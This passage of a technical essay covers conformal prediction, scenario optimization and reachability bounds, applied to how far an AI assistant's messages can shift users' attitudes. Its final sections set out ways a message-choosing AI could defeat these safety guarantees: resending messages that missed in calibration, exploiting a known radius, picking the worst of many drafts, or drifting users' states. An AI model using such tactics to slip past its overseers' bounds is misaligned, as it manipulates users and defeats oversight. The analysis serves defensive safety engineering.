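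A holdout test can only show that a set is too small. If the engineers enlarge the set because of the misses they saw, they need either new test data or a method that accounts for the adjustment.

### Adjusting the size by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes that adjustment in advance by fixing a rule for the size. It starts from a nonconformity score, a number that says how far an observed response lies from the prediction. In the running example the score for conversation i is the absolute error,

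$$s_i=|y_i-4u_i|,$$

where yᵢ is the observed change in attitude. The engineers compute this for all 199 calibration conversations, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 200\times0.9\rceil=180.$$

Suppose the 180th smallest score is 3 points. Then q = 3, and the set for a message of intensity u runs from 4u − 3 to 4u + 3. This is a change of −1 to 5 points for a message of intensity 0.5, and 1 to 7 points for the strongest message.

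The guarantee follows from the earlier argument about ranks. The "+1" in the formula allows for the new conversation, whose score the engineers don't know yet. Lindemann and colleagues handle it by adding an infinite score to the list, the most pessimistic assumption about the missing value. They also show that coverage is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1) if the scores have a continuous distribution. For 199 conversations this upper limit is 90.5%, so the set is not needlessly large for the chosen score.

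A different score can give a better set. The radius of 3 applies to every message, although weak messages may produce much smaller errors than strong ones. The engineers could divide each error by the typical error for a message of that intensity, estimated from the data they used to fit the model. The interval would then be narrower for weak messages and wider for strong ones, and the average guarantee would stay the same.

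A similar adjustment helps with conversations of several turns, where errors tend to grow. Let the model predict a path ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T of attitudes, and let σ_t be the typical error at turn t. The score for the whole conversation is

$$s=\max_{t=1,\dots,T}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\sigma_t},$$

and the set at turn t is ŷ_t ± qσ_t. One conversation still gives one score, so longer conversations do not require more of them. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* shows how much the division can matter when a state has several components. In a simulation in which the noise was 20 times larger in one component than in the others, omitting it made the final set 554 times as large.

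### A radius that holds with confidence 1−δ

To have confidence 1−δ in the one radius they will actually use, the engineers take a higher rank than the 180th. Vovk's result says how much higher. They find the largest k for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}\le\delta$$

and use the (k+1)-th largest score as the radius. With 199 conversations and α = 0.1, this is the 187th smallest score for δ = 0.05 and the 189th for δ = 0.01. There are also closed formulas that avoid the sum. For δ = 0.05, the two that Lindemann and colleagues print lead to the 198th and the 197th score, so they give up some precision for convenience.

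At least one k must satisfy the condition, which requires (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is again 44 conversations, with the largest score as the radius. This matches the holdout test because all 44 conversations pass when the radius equals their largest score.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* tested both ranks on a simulated linear system with five state variables. With 100 calibration paths and α = δ = 0.05, the average version uses the fifth-largest score and the version with confidence uses the second-largest. Across 1,000 fresh calibration samples, the probability that a new score was within the radius was below 95% in 44.2% of samples for the average version and 3.7% for the version with confidence. Using the second-largest score made the final set 27% larger by volume. This increase shrinks with more data, from 39% at 59 paths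 to 6% at 1,000 and 3% at 5,000.

Vovk's condition is also the discarding condition of scenario optimization with d = 1. The radius is the only parameter, and the smallest q that is at least as large as every score left after discarding the k largest is the (k+1)-th largest score. A conformal radius and a one-parameter scenario program therefore give the same set when α, δ and the data are the same, so the engineers can use whichever description suits their problem. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) worked out this connection for average coverage in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*.

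### A learned model plus an error margin

So far, the set in the running example depends on a known message, but a reachable set should cover every message the assistant might send. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, build such sets in three steps. First, they train a neural network to predict the system's whole path from its starting state. Then they use software that traces a set of inputs through the network to compute a region containing its predictions for every permitted starting state. Finally, they calibrate the network's largest scaled error on fresh paths and widen the region by that amount in every direction.

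For the assistant, the permitted messages would replace the starting states. The predictions 4u, for u between 0 and 1, range from 0 to 4 points, and widening this range by 3 on each side gives a set from −3 to 7. This set includes the prediction for every message, however persuasive, but the guarantee is still an average over the recorded messages.

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025), a follow-up, makes the error region smaller. The original region is a box centred on zero, with sides parallel to the axes. This box is larger than necessary if the model is biased. For example, errors that always lie between 0 and 4 need an interval from −4 to 4 if it must be centred on zero, but one centred on 2 can be half as wide. The box is also larger than necessary if errors in different quantities rise and fall together, because it then includes corners where errors almost never occur.

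Hashemi and colleagues shift and rotate the box using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the errors vary most. They compute these directions from the training errors, then calibrate the box's size on new paths. They also replace the single large network with many small ones, each predicting one part of the path directly from the starting state. This avoids the errors that accumulate when a one-step model is fed its own predictions.

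They tried the method on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and a powertrain with 27, which they ran for 4,000 time steps. For the quadcopter, they aimed for 99.99% coverage with 20,000 calibration paths. That is enough to guarantee this coverage on average over calibration samples, but even with the largest score as the threshold, true coverage would fall below 99.99% in about 14% of samples. Guaranteeing 99.99% coverage with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 paths. For the powertrain, they also raised the rank of the score used as the threshold to allow for a limited change of distribution.

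Keeping the model and the error separate makes the sets larger. In the five-variable linear system, *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* compared a model-plus-error set with two sets whose size came directly from the observed states. When the test paths had the same distribution as the calibration data, the model-plus-error set contained practically all of them, against a target of 95%, and the direct sets contained about 98%. The model-plus-error set had about six times the volume of the others. This extra volume has no benefit while the inputs stay the same, but it may help when they change.

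### Christoffel-function sets

Neither a model nor a simple shape is necessary if the engineers let the data suggest the outline of the set. Christoffel functions do this with polynomials. For a response x, let v(x) be the list of all products of its components up to some degree, such as (1, x, x²) for a single score and degree two. From N fitting samples, compute

$$M=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}v(x_i)v(x_i)^{\top},\qquad C(x)=v(x)^{\top}M^{-1}v(x).$$

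C is the inverse Christoffel function of the data. It is small where samples are common and grows quickly away from them, so the set consists of all x with C(x) below some cutoff. At degree one, C(x) for a single score is 1 plus the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, and the set is an interval around the mean. Higher degrees can produce sets in several pieces, which would be useful if a message moved some users towards its position and others away from it. An interval covering both groups would have to include the empty region between them.

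Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, proposed these sets for reachability and used statistical learning theory to prove a guarantee that holds with high confidence. Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, instead chose the cutoff by conformal prediction. They used C(x) as the nonconformity score and set the cutoff to a ranked score from separate calibration data. Hashemi and colleagues judge that this makes better use of the data.

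Tebjou and colleagues also describe a version that uses full conformal prediction and needs no calibration set. It refits the Christoffel function with each candidate response included and checks whether that response would then look unusual. Refitting for so many candidates is normally slow, but this function can be updated incrementally.

The main limitation is that the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the number of scores. At degree four, a single attitude score gives five terms and a path of ten scores gives 1,001. M can be inverted only if there are at least as many fitting samples as terms, so Christoffel functions suit an attitude at the end of a conversation much better than its course over many turns. To make the set depend on the message, engineers can fit the function to pairs of message intensity and response, then read off the responses allowed at a given intensity.

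### The 2026 comparison

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak compared the guarantees in theory and on the Duffing oscillator. They fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated end states by scenario optimization and then applied the other methods to it. They set δ to one in a billion throughout.

The first comparison, averaged over 50 trials, was between holdout testing and conformal prediction. Holdout testing left the ellipse at its original volume of 19.5 and bounded the miss rate at 2.26% with 1,500 fresh samples and 0.73% with 15,000. Conformal prediction gave a bound of 2.80% with 1,500 samples, for sets with volumes of 19.1 to 19.7, and 0.84% with 15,000, for volumes of 19.4 to 19.6.

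Conformal prediction came out slightly worse because the paper's comparison set the conformal rank from the number of misses in the holdout test. The ordinary guarantee requires a rank fixed in advance, so the guarantee had to be made to hold for all n + 1 possible numbers of misses at once, which meant dividing δ by n + 1. The paper notes that earlier work used the observed number without this correction. Engineers who choose α before looking at the data do not need it.

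Dietrich and colleagues compared conformal prediction with scenario optimization by resizing the same ellipse with each method at α = 0.05. With 72,347 samples, scenario optimization discarded 3,231 of them, and the two methods gave nearly identical sets, each 2.6 units of volume smaller than the original. With 1,047 samples, scenario optimization discarded six and reduced the volume by only 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2. They conclude that conformal prediction needs more data to give a guarantee with confidence, and they recommend scenario optimization or a holdout test for most reachability problems.

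That conclusion depends on the version of conformal prediction they used. They kept the rank that gives 95% coverage on average and chose the number of samples so that the true coverage would almost certainly be close to 95%, which for 1,047 samples meant within 5 percentage points. The smaller conformal set was therefore guaranteed to cover only about 90% of end states, while the scenario set was guaranteed to cover 95%.

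The scenario set was also larger than necessary because its number of discards came from a simplified formula. The exact condition allows 15 discards instead of six. Vovk's condition also allows 15, so at equal guarantees the two methods would have produced the same ellipse from the 1,047 samples.

Their theorem about when the methods agree has a related difficulty. It sets α by a formula in n and δ, and for any δ below about 0.37 this α is smaller than 1/(n+1), which makes the conformal radius infinite. They report that the equations were numerically unstable and used large samples instead, but the exact binomial condition gives the equivalence without this problem.

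The experiments also use a single simulated system with two state variables, where independent samples take almost no effort to generate. When the samples are people, the number of users is a tighter limit. If the engineers already have a set and only want to evaluate it, a holdout test is simplest. If they have a reasonable response model and need a radius, conformal prediction is easier to use than a scenario program, without any loss. Scenario optimization is most useful when they want to fit the model and the set together and can do so with few parameters.

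The sample sizes in the table are the smallest that can give α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. For holdout testing and the conformal methods, they exclude the data used to build the model or the original set.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees for unchanged people and inputs | Fewest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario optimization, all samples inside | Independent samples; a convex problem with d parameters and one best solution | At most α misses, with confidence 1−δ | 64 for an interval |
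| Scenario optimization with discarding | The same, and every discarded sample must improve the solution | At most α misses, with confidence 1−δ | 90 for an interval with one sample discarded |
| After-the-fact scenario bound | Independent samples, one best solution and a count of support samples | A bound on misses, known after solving, with confidence 1−δ | 107 for an interval |
| Holdout testing | A finished set of any kind and independent fresh samples | A bound on misses, known after testing, with confidence 1−δ | 44 with no misses, 64 with one |
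| Conformal prediction, average version | A fitted model and exchangeable scores | Coverage of at least 1−α, averaged over calibration samples | 9, with no δ |
| Conformal prediction with confidence | A fitted model and independent scores | At most α misses, with confidence 1−δ | 44 |
| Learned model plus error margin | A model whose predictions engineers can enclose for all permitted inputs, and fresh error scores | The same as the conformal version that sets the margin | 9 or 44 |
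| Christoffel set with a conformal cutoff | At least as many fitting samples as polynomial terms, and fresh scores | The same as the conformal version that sets the cutoff | 9 or 44 |

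## Bounding what any available input could produce

The sets computed so far leave out responses that were rare in the data, and a response can be rare for two reasons. Every message might produce it about once in 10,000 conversations, so the choice of message makes no difference. Or one message in 10,000 might produce it every time, so an assistant could cause it in any conversation by sending that message. A guarantee that holds for every input can leave out the first kind of response but not the second, and a list of recorded responses looks the same in both cases.

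To guarantee something for every permitted input, engineers need to know which responses those inputs could produce. Sampling can show that a response is possible, but it can't show that one is impossible, because an input nobody sampled might produce it. Ruling a response out requires an assumption about how the system works.

### Sampling the outcomes of a dialogue

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from Apple, treats dialogue with a generative model as a control system. The system being controlled is a language or image model, not a person. The input is the user's prompt, and a scoring function turns the model's reply into an outcome, such as the formality of a text or the number of objects in a picture.

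They divide the possible outcomes into N bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1 for a formality score between 0 and 1. Then they run the dialogue m times from the same opening, with randomly sampled prompts, and record which bins the outcomes fall into. If a bin has probability at least p, all m samples miss it with probability at most (1−p)^m. The probability of missing at least one such bin is then at most N(1−p)^m. Setting this to at most δ and solving for m gives the main part of their bound:

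$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

The second term is larger unless p is large. The bound assumes nothing about the model except that its outcomes have a limited range, but the number of samples required grows quickly as p falls. The table uses N = 20 and δ = 0.05.

| Bin probability p | Samples the bound requires | Chance that 597 samples miss a given bin of probability p | Chance that 10,000 random tries find it |
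|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 597 | 0.25% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 5,989 | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0001 | about 60,000 | 94% | 63% |

Engineers who run 597 dialogues can be 95% confident that they have seen every bin with a probability of at least 1%. They would probably have missed an outcome with a probability of 0.01%, but 10,000 random dialogues would have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A popular assistant has many more conversations than that, and an AI that selects its messages for their effect could need far fewer to produce the outcome.

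Cheng and colleagues describe a target outside the estimated set as unreachable with confidence 1−δ, but the theorem supports only the claim that a sampled prompt reaches it with probability below p. Their worked example tests whether prompts can bring a model's toxicity score to every level between 0 and 0.4, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. It uses 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073, apparently because they took one of the two logarithms to base 10. With 2,204 samples, the proof guarantees only about 12% confidence instead of 95%.

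Their experiments show how much the estimated set depends on the prompts. In the formality experiment, they asked three small language models for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality. After a wrong answer, they told the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. None covered the full range when the first prompt contained no examples. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

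"Covering the range" here means that each level can be reached from at least 90% of opening prompts. To estimate this, Cheng and colleagues keep only the levels that they reached from every opening prompt they sampled. This can easily leave out a level that meets the 90% standard, although they say it never does. Their settings require at least 57 opening prompts, and a level reachable from 95% of prompts would be reached from all 57 only about 5% of the time. SmolLM3-3B may therefore be more controllable than the result suggests.

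The image requests were for 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects, although its counts rose and fell with the number requested. The experiment also shows that p has to be smaller when there are more bins. A perfect model would produce each of the 21 counts with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, which is below the p = 0.05 used here, so the theorem would not guarantee finding any of them.

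A check of the bound on Gemma3-4B's formality scores used 10,000 responses as a stand-in for the true distribution. The formula required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough, a modest excess for a bound that holds for any model.

The more serious limit, which Cheng and colleagues state, is that the guarantee does not transfer to a new distribution of prompts or openings, or to a new scoring function. The probability p applies only to the distribution of prompts that the engineers sampled, so a user with different habits may often produce an outcome that almost never appeared in the samples.

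The same mathematics would apply if the roles were reversed, with the assistant's message as the input and the user's attitude as the outcome. But engineers cannot restart a person from the same opening 597 times, as they can a model. They would need 597 different users, or about 60,000 for p = 0.0001, and the result would describe the population instead of any one user. Simulated users would be cheaper, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulation. The method could be used more directly to find which messages an assistant can produce, which would help define the set U of permitted inputs.

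Measuring several attitudes at once requires more samples. With ten bins per attitude, p must be at most 0.1 for one attitude, 0.01 for two and 0.001 for three for every combination to count. At δ = 0.05, the bound then requires 51, 757 and 9,899 samples. Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe, when there are too many combinations. Even with two bins, rare outcomes require many samples, about 37,000 at p = 0.0001.

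### How many samples the shape of the set requires

A set with a small miss probability can still leave out responses that are far outside it. Suppose nearly all users move by less than 7 points, but a few move by 40. A set that stops at 7 has a small miss probability, yet its edge is 33 points from a response that occurs. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to make this distance error small. They measure it by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either the estimated set or the true set to the nearest point in the other.

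Without further assumptions, no number of samples is enough, because part of the reachable set could have an arbitrarily small probability. They therefore assume that the set of starting states has no thin spikes and that random sampling does not neglect any part of it. They also assume a limit L on how quickly nearby paths can separate, so that over a time T the distance between two paths grows by a factor of at most e^{LT}. For a state with D components, the number of samples needed to get within a distance r is then, apart from constants and a logarithm, of the order

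$$\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{D},$$

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. Liu and colleagues prove that roughly this many samples are enough for the estimate to come within r of every reachable point, provided that it contains all the sampled endpoints. (A separate condition has to stop the estimate from extending too far beyond the true set.) They also prove that no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth in the worst case.

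Suppose r is a tenth of R, paths separate by at most a factor of two, and δ = 0.05. The lower limit is then about 12 samples for a state with one component, 11,500 for four components and more than 11 billion for ten. These figures are for the hardest problem in the class, and many real problems will be easier, but they are still a reason to track one or two attitude scores instead of ten.

Using earlier samples to choose new ones reduces the number needed, but that number still grows with the number of state variables. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two to four links and compared uniform sampling with a heuristic that looks for starting states with informative endpoints. According to their fitted trends, halving the error with four state variables took about 12 times as many samples under uniform sampling and 7 times as many with the heuristic. With eight state variables, it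 took about 65 and 23 times as many, respectively. Their lower limit does not cover this kind of heuristic, because each new sample depends on the earlier ones.

The theory also covers only systems with no free input or with a fixed controller that chooses the input. An assistant with a fixed policy could qualify if users' responses had no random part, but an assistant that may send any message does not, because its reachable set is a union over all possible message sequences. Liu and colleagues point out that the probability of an endpoint would then depend on how the inputs were sampled, and that important regions could have very low probability. Engineers therefore cannot use the figures above to determine how many conversations they need to find the most extreme response that any message could produce.

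### Sending the whole input set through a response model

The alternative is to calculate the extreme responses from a model. The method in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* starts by fitting a linear response model with matrices A and B. It then applies the model to entire sets instead of individual inputs:

$$\mathcal{N}_{t+1}=A\,\mathcal{N}_t+B\,U.$$

Here 𝒩ₜ contains the model's predictions at step t for every permitted start and every permitted sequence of inputs. The sum adds each point of one set to each point of the other. The method uses zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides, because a computer can multiply and add them quickly and exactly. It then widens each 𝒩ₜ by a conformal error margin. For one message in the running example, this again gives the set from −3 to 7.

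An adversary cannot choose a permitted input whose prediction lies outside 𝒩ₜ. The error margin is less reliable, because q still comes from randomly chosen inputs and the model's errors could be larger for the inputs an adversary prefers.

The paper gives conditions under which the margin can be repaired. If the true system is linear, the prediction error is the sum of a part due to noise and a part due to errors in A and B. If the noise distribution does not depend on the inputs, a new policy can change only the second part. Suppose this part never exceeds ρ, in the same units as q, for any permitted start and inputs. Replacing q with q + 2ρ then restores the guarantee for every policy that stays within U, including one that adapts to the person's responses. One ρ covers how much the calibration errors may understate the noise, and the other covers how wrong the model may be on the new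 inputs.

With q = 3 and ρ = 1, the set in the running example would run from −5 to 9 instead of −3 to 7, and the guarantee would hold for every input. But the engineers would have to know that the model's average prediction is never off by more than one point for any permitted message, and the calibration data cannot establish this without further assumptions. The paper leaves estimating ρ from data to future work.

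Its experiments with changed inputs used the same five-variable linear system as before. In the hardest test, each path started at a corner of the starting set and received a constant extreme input, chosen to take it as far as possible from the central path. The calibrated sets contained practically every path, against a target of 95%. The two smaller sets, calibrated directly on observed states, covered only 66.7% and 11.3%. Separating the prediction from the error helped here, but the system satisfied both conditions, linearity and unchanged noise, and the model was accurate. The paper's nonlinear system has no inputs, so the experiments provide no evidence about adversarial inputs to a nonlinear system.

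People are unlikely to meet the noise condition. For example, messages with an intensity above 0.95 might move half of users 10 points more than predicted and the other half 10 points less. The prediction of 4u would still be correct on average, so ρ = 0. These messages make up only 5% of the calibration data, so q could still be 3 and average coverage could still be 90%. Yet all the responses to them would lie outside the set from −3 to 7, so an assistant that sent only these messages would have zero coverage.

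A stricter method uses no calibration and instead encloses every linear model consistent with the data and a known bound on the noise. Its sets contain every response that those models could produce under any permitted input and any noise sequence within the bound. These sets can be far larger than the calibrated ones. With the true noise bound, the final sets had on average 2.6 times the volume of the calibrated ones for one type of noise and about 47 million times for another. For attitudes, the only safe bound on the noise may again be the whole scale.

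### Worst cases from an assumed human model

Bansal and colleagues make the bound depend on an assumed model of how people choose their actions. In their example, a person in a room is walking towards one of two goals, and a robot does not know which. The model gives each walking direction a probability, highest for directions towards the person's goal. A standard Bayesian predictor would use these probabilities to compute a full distribution of future positions, which can be badly wrong if the person walks straight between the two goals.

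At each moment, the method allows the person to take any action whose probability under the model is above a threshold, and it treats all of these actions as equally possible. Each action would also change the robot's belief about the goal, which changes the actions allowed next. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then finds every combination of position and belief that some sequence of allowed actions could produce. The predicted set consists of the positions in these combinations.

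With the threshold at zero, the set contains everywhere the person could physically walk. A higher threshold gives a smaller set that relies more on the model. The set is less sensitive to a wrong initial belief than the Bayesian prediction, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each action falls. The same computation can also be used to find how long a robot with a wrong belief would take to recognise the person's true goal. The group's later work on robust prediction includes Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2021), *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*.

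The threshold alone does not determine the probability that the person ends up outside the set. Suppose the person's goal is known and their direction at each step follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45 degrees, as in the example. Excluding directions more than 90 degrees off course removes about 4.6% of the probability at each step. If the steps were independent, about 37% of ten-step walks would include at least one excluded direction, though many of those walks would still end inside the set.

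No threshold protects against a model that gives too little probability to an action the person actually takes. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) notes that this can always happen because no model is perfect. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues) proposes detecting it by checking how rational the person's actions look under the model. If they look irrational, the model probably describes the person's behavior poorly. This check can warn the robot only after the person has started to behave unexpectedly.

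Bansal and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to our question because it takes the worst case over the person's actions, and its equations for the person's movement contain no input from the robot. To bound what an assistant could make a user believe, engineers would have to add the assistant's message as a second input and search over both messages and user actions. They would also need a model of which responses to each message are plausible, and a wrong assumption about one persuasive message could invalidate the whole bound.

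### When the user does the steering

If engineers know the equations of the system being steered, they can work out exactly what the available inputs could produce. Dean, Rich and Recht do this for a film recommender in *Recommendations and User Agency*. The user supplies the input by rating films, and the recommender responds. A user can reach a film if some permitted change to their ratings would make the system recommend it. Recourse is the share of unseen films that a user can reach, and availability is the share of all films that at least one user can reach.

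The recommender describes each film and each user by a list of d numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, then recommends the unseen film with the highest prediction. If d = 1 and three films have the values 1, 5 and 9, a user with a positive number gets the third film and a user with a negative number gets the first. The middle film never has the highest prediction, whatever the user's ratings are. More generally, a film can have the highest prediction only if the point given by its d numbers is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the points of all the films.

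Sampling ratings cannot prove this because, as Dean, Rich and Recht point out, it gives only lower bounds on availability and recourse. Analysing the equations distinguishes unlikely outcomes from impossible ones. When a system recommends several films at once, the exact calculation becomes too slow, so they use a quicker test that can confirm that a film is available but not that it is unavailable.

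They applied the quicker test to a public dataset of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. For users who had rated fewer than 100 films, it confirmed that about 60% of films were available with d = 16, and about 99% with d = 256 or 512. The 60% is a lower limit, since the test may miss some available films, but they treat it as the availability itself.

A film that one user can reach may be out of reach for another. If every film is available and ratings can take any value, a user who can change d suitably different ratings has full recourse. A more complex recommender therefore makes more films available but requires more ratings to reach them. When users could only rate five newly recommended films, the simpler models gave them more recourse. Rating five random films gave slightly more recourse than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings.

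## Why the guarantee fails when the AI chooses its inputs

The conformal guarantee depends on the new conversation's error being equally likely to have any rank among the 200. An AI that chooses its messages can break this condition in four ways. A repair for one may do nothing for another, so engineers need to know which one has happened.

To see where each enters the proof, let x be a user's state before the message, u the message and y the response. If the assistant always follows the same policy π, the joint density of the 200 conversations is

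$$\prod_{i=1}^{200} p(x_i)\,\pi(u_i\mid x_i)\,p(y_i\mid x_i,u_i).$$

The last factor is the response law, the true distribution of a user's responses given the user's state and the AI's message. The response model approximates this distribution. Every conversation contributes the same three factors, so swapping two conversations leaves the product unchanged, and the argument from ranks applies.

A swap changes the product if the new conversation has a different policy, a policy that depends on the other 199 conversations, a different distribution of states, or a different response law. Scenario optimization and holdout testing are vulnerable to the same four changes.

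### New messages, unchanged response law

Suppose the engineers deploy a new assistant whose messages can have intensities up to 2. Users respond to each message exactly as they would have before. But above u = 1, where there are no data, the true average change exceeds the prediction by 8(u − 1) points. Individual responses vary around the average with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1.82, which gives the radius-3 set its 90% coverage up to u = 1.

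| Message intensity | Set for the change in attitude | True average change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 4 | 90% |
| 1.25 | 2 to 8 | 7 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 3 to 9 | 10 | 29% |
| 1.75 | 4 to 10 | 13 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 to 11 | 16 | 0.3% |

This does not show up in the calibration data. The model is right about every recorded message, so 199 million conversations of the same kind would also give a radius of about 3.

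*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) writes the proof in a form that makes it easy to see where the guarantee fails. Suppose we are given all 200 conversations in random order and have to guess which one is new. Under exchangeability, each has probability 1/200. If the new conversation came from a different policy, each conversation's probability is proportional to the likelihood ratio of its message under the new policy versus the old. If the new message has intensity 2, which is impossible under the old policy, we would know at once which conversation was new and could infer nothing about its error from the ranks of the other 199 errors.

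### Messages chosen from the calibration data

The policy can also depend on the calibration data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (a covariate is an input). They define it in three steps. First, someone draws a dataset independently from one distribution. The dataset then determines a new distribution of inputs, by any rule that ignores the order of the data. Finally, the new input comes from that distribution and its response from the unchanged response law. Their main example is an engineer who measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to propose a protein that should glow more brightly than any of those measured.

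In the running example, suppose the message alone decides whether a response is a miss. With q at the 180th smallest error, 19 of the recorded conversations lie outside the set. An assistant that finds these conversations and resends one of their messages will produce a miss every time, so coverage is zero. A filter that blocks unusual messages would let all 19 through, because they come from the original data.

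Knowing q can be enough to create the dependence. Suppose the assistant sends the strongest message whose set does not go above a change of 6 points. That message has intensity (6 − q)/4, which is 0.75 if q is 3, but 0.875 if an unrepresentative sample gives a q of 2.5. A set that is too narrow by chance therefore also leads to a stronger message. If the model's errors grow with intensity, coverage falls both because the set is too narrow and because the errors are larger.

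Engineers can prevent this dependence by keeping the calibration conversations away from the AI. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that if training data separate from the calibration data determine the new inputs, the problem is an ordinary change of inputs. The engineers therefore must not retrain the assistant on the calibration conversations, show it q, or choose between policies by comparing the sets computed from those conversations.

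### Messages that change the user's state

The guarantee can fail over a long conversation even if every message is ordinary. Suppose the calibration users began between 40 and 60 on the attitude scale and received one message each. The assistant now sends each user ten messages of intensity 0.5. If each message moves the user by 2 points, someone who began at 60 ends at 80, where no calibration user started. The distribution of states, p(x), has changed even though the response law has not. The response model may be wrong in these new states, for example because users near the top of the scale have little room left to move. In the car-and-pedestrian simulation of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, coverage collapsed when the car's policy changed.

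If we count the user's current state as part of the input, this is a case of what Prinster and colleagues call multistep feedback covariate shift, in which each new input can depend on all earlier inputs and responses, while the distribution of responses to a given input stays fixed. In their simulations of protein design, a model chose one new protein to measure at each of five steps. Ordinary conformal prediction, which assumes that the data distribution doesn't change, fell below its target coverage. A correction for one step of feedback worked at the first step but fell below the target at the next three, so a check after one step would have missed the problem.

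The slider may also not capture the whole state. One user may have started at 70, while another reached 70 after ten persuasive messages and is now tired of them. The same message could affect these two users differently, although the response model treats them as identical. To the engineers, this would look like a change in the response law.

### Users who change how they respond

The response law itself can also change, because people learn. If an assistant makes emotional appeals to everyone, users may start to recognise them and push back. Suppose a message of intensity 0.5 used to move users up by 2 points on average and now moves them down by 2. The set for this message still runs from −1 to 5, but its coverage falls from 90% to 29%, even though the message is the same and its intensity is in the middle of the recorded range.

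*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies distributions that depend on the predictor in use. In one example, a bank lends to applicants above a credit threshold. Receiving a loan changes a borrower's chance of default, so moving the threshold changes the data the bank will use for its next decision. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers people who change their own inputs in response to a predictor.

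Old conversations are much less useful when people's responses to the same message have changed than when only the messages have changed. Reweighting the conversations can correct for a known change in the AI's policy, but only if people still respond to the same message in the same way. Otherwise the engineers need new responses, or a bound on how much the response law could have changed.

### Picking the worst of several messages

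An AI can reduce coverage just by choosing among messages that its old policy might have sent.

Let m(u) be the probability that the response to message u is a miss. Under the old policy, the average of m(u) is α. Suppose the AI now drafts k messages independently from that policy and sends the one with the highest miss probability. If the message alone decides whether there is a miss, m(u) is always 0 or 1. The AI then fails to produce a miss only if the set covers the responses to all k drafts, so

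$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^k.$$

With α = 0.1, this is 41% for five drafts and 88% for 20.

If every message has the same 10% miss probability, choosing among drafts makes no difference. Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. To see that none can be worse than the formula, let G(t) be the share of messages with a miss probability above t. The average of the highest miss probability among k drafts is

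$$\int_0^1 \big(1-(1-G(t))^k\big)\,dt \;\le\; 1-(1-\alpha)^k.$$

The inequality holds because G(t) averages α over t, and 1 − (1 − g)^k is a concave function of g.

The AI can have this effect without looking for misses. Suppose the set misses the response to every message with an intensity above 0.9 and to no others. An assistant that selects for persuasiveness sends the draft with the highest intensity of its 20, because the model predicts the largest effect for that draft. With probability 88%, that draft has an intensity above 0.9 and the set misses the response.

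To bring the miss rate back to 10% with 20 drafts, the engineers need a set with a much lower miss rate per draft:

$$1-0.9^{1/20}\approx0.53\%.$$

The usual conformal rank gives a finite radius at this rate only with at least 190 calibration scores. The engineers in the running example have 199, so they can get a finite radius by using their largest error. Ranking the calibration and draft scores together lowers the minimum to 180, because with 20 drafts the largest of the 200 errors belongs to a draft with probability 20/200. To be 95% confident that the particular set they compute meets this rate, the engineers would need 569 calibration scores.

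These numbers grow in proportion to the number of drafts. An assistant that chooses from 1,000 drafts would need about 9,500 scores for the average guarantee. The calculation assumes that every draft comes from the old policy. If the AI edits its drafts to make them more effective, or trains on their results, there may be no k that describes what it does.

### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The response falls inside the set" is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than this distance:

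$$\text{coverage under the new policy}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{old}},P_{\text{new}}).$$

Here each P is the joint distribution of states, messages and responses, so the bound applies whether the new policy changes the messages, the states or the response law. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a version for a changed predictor.

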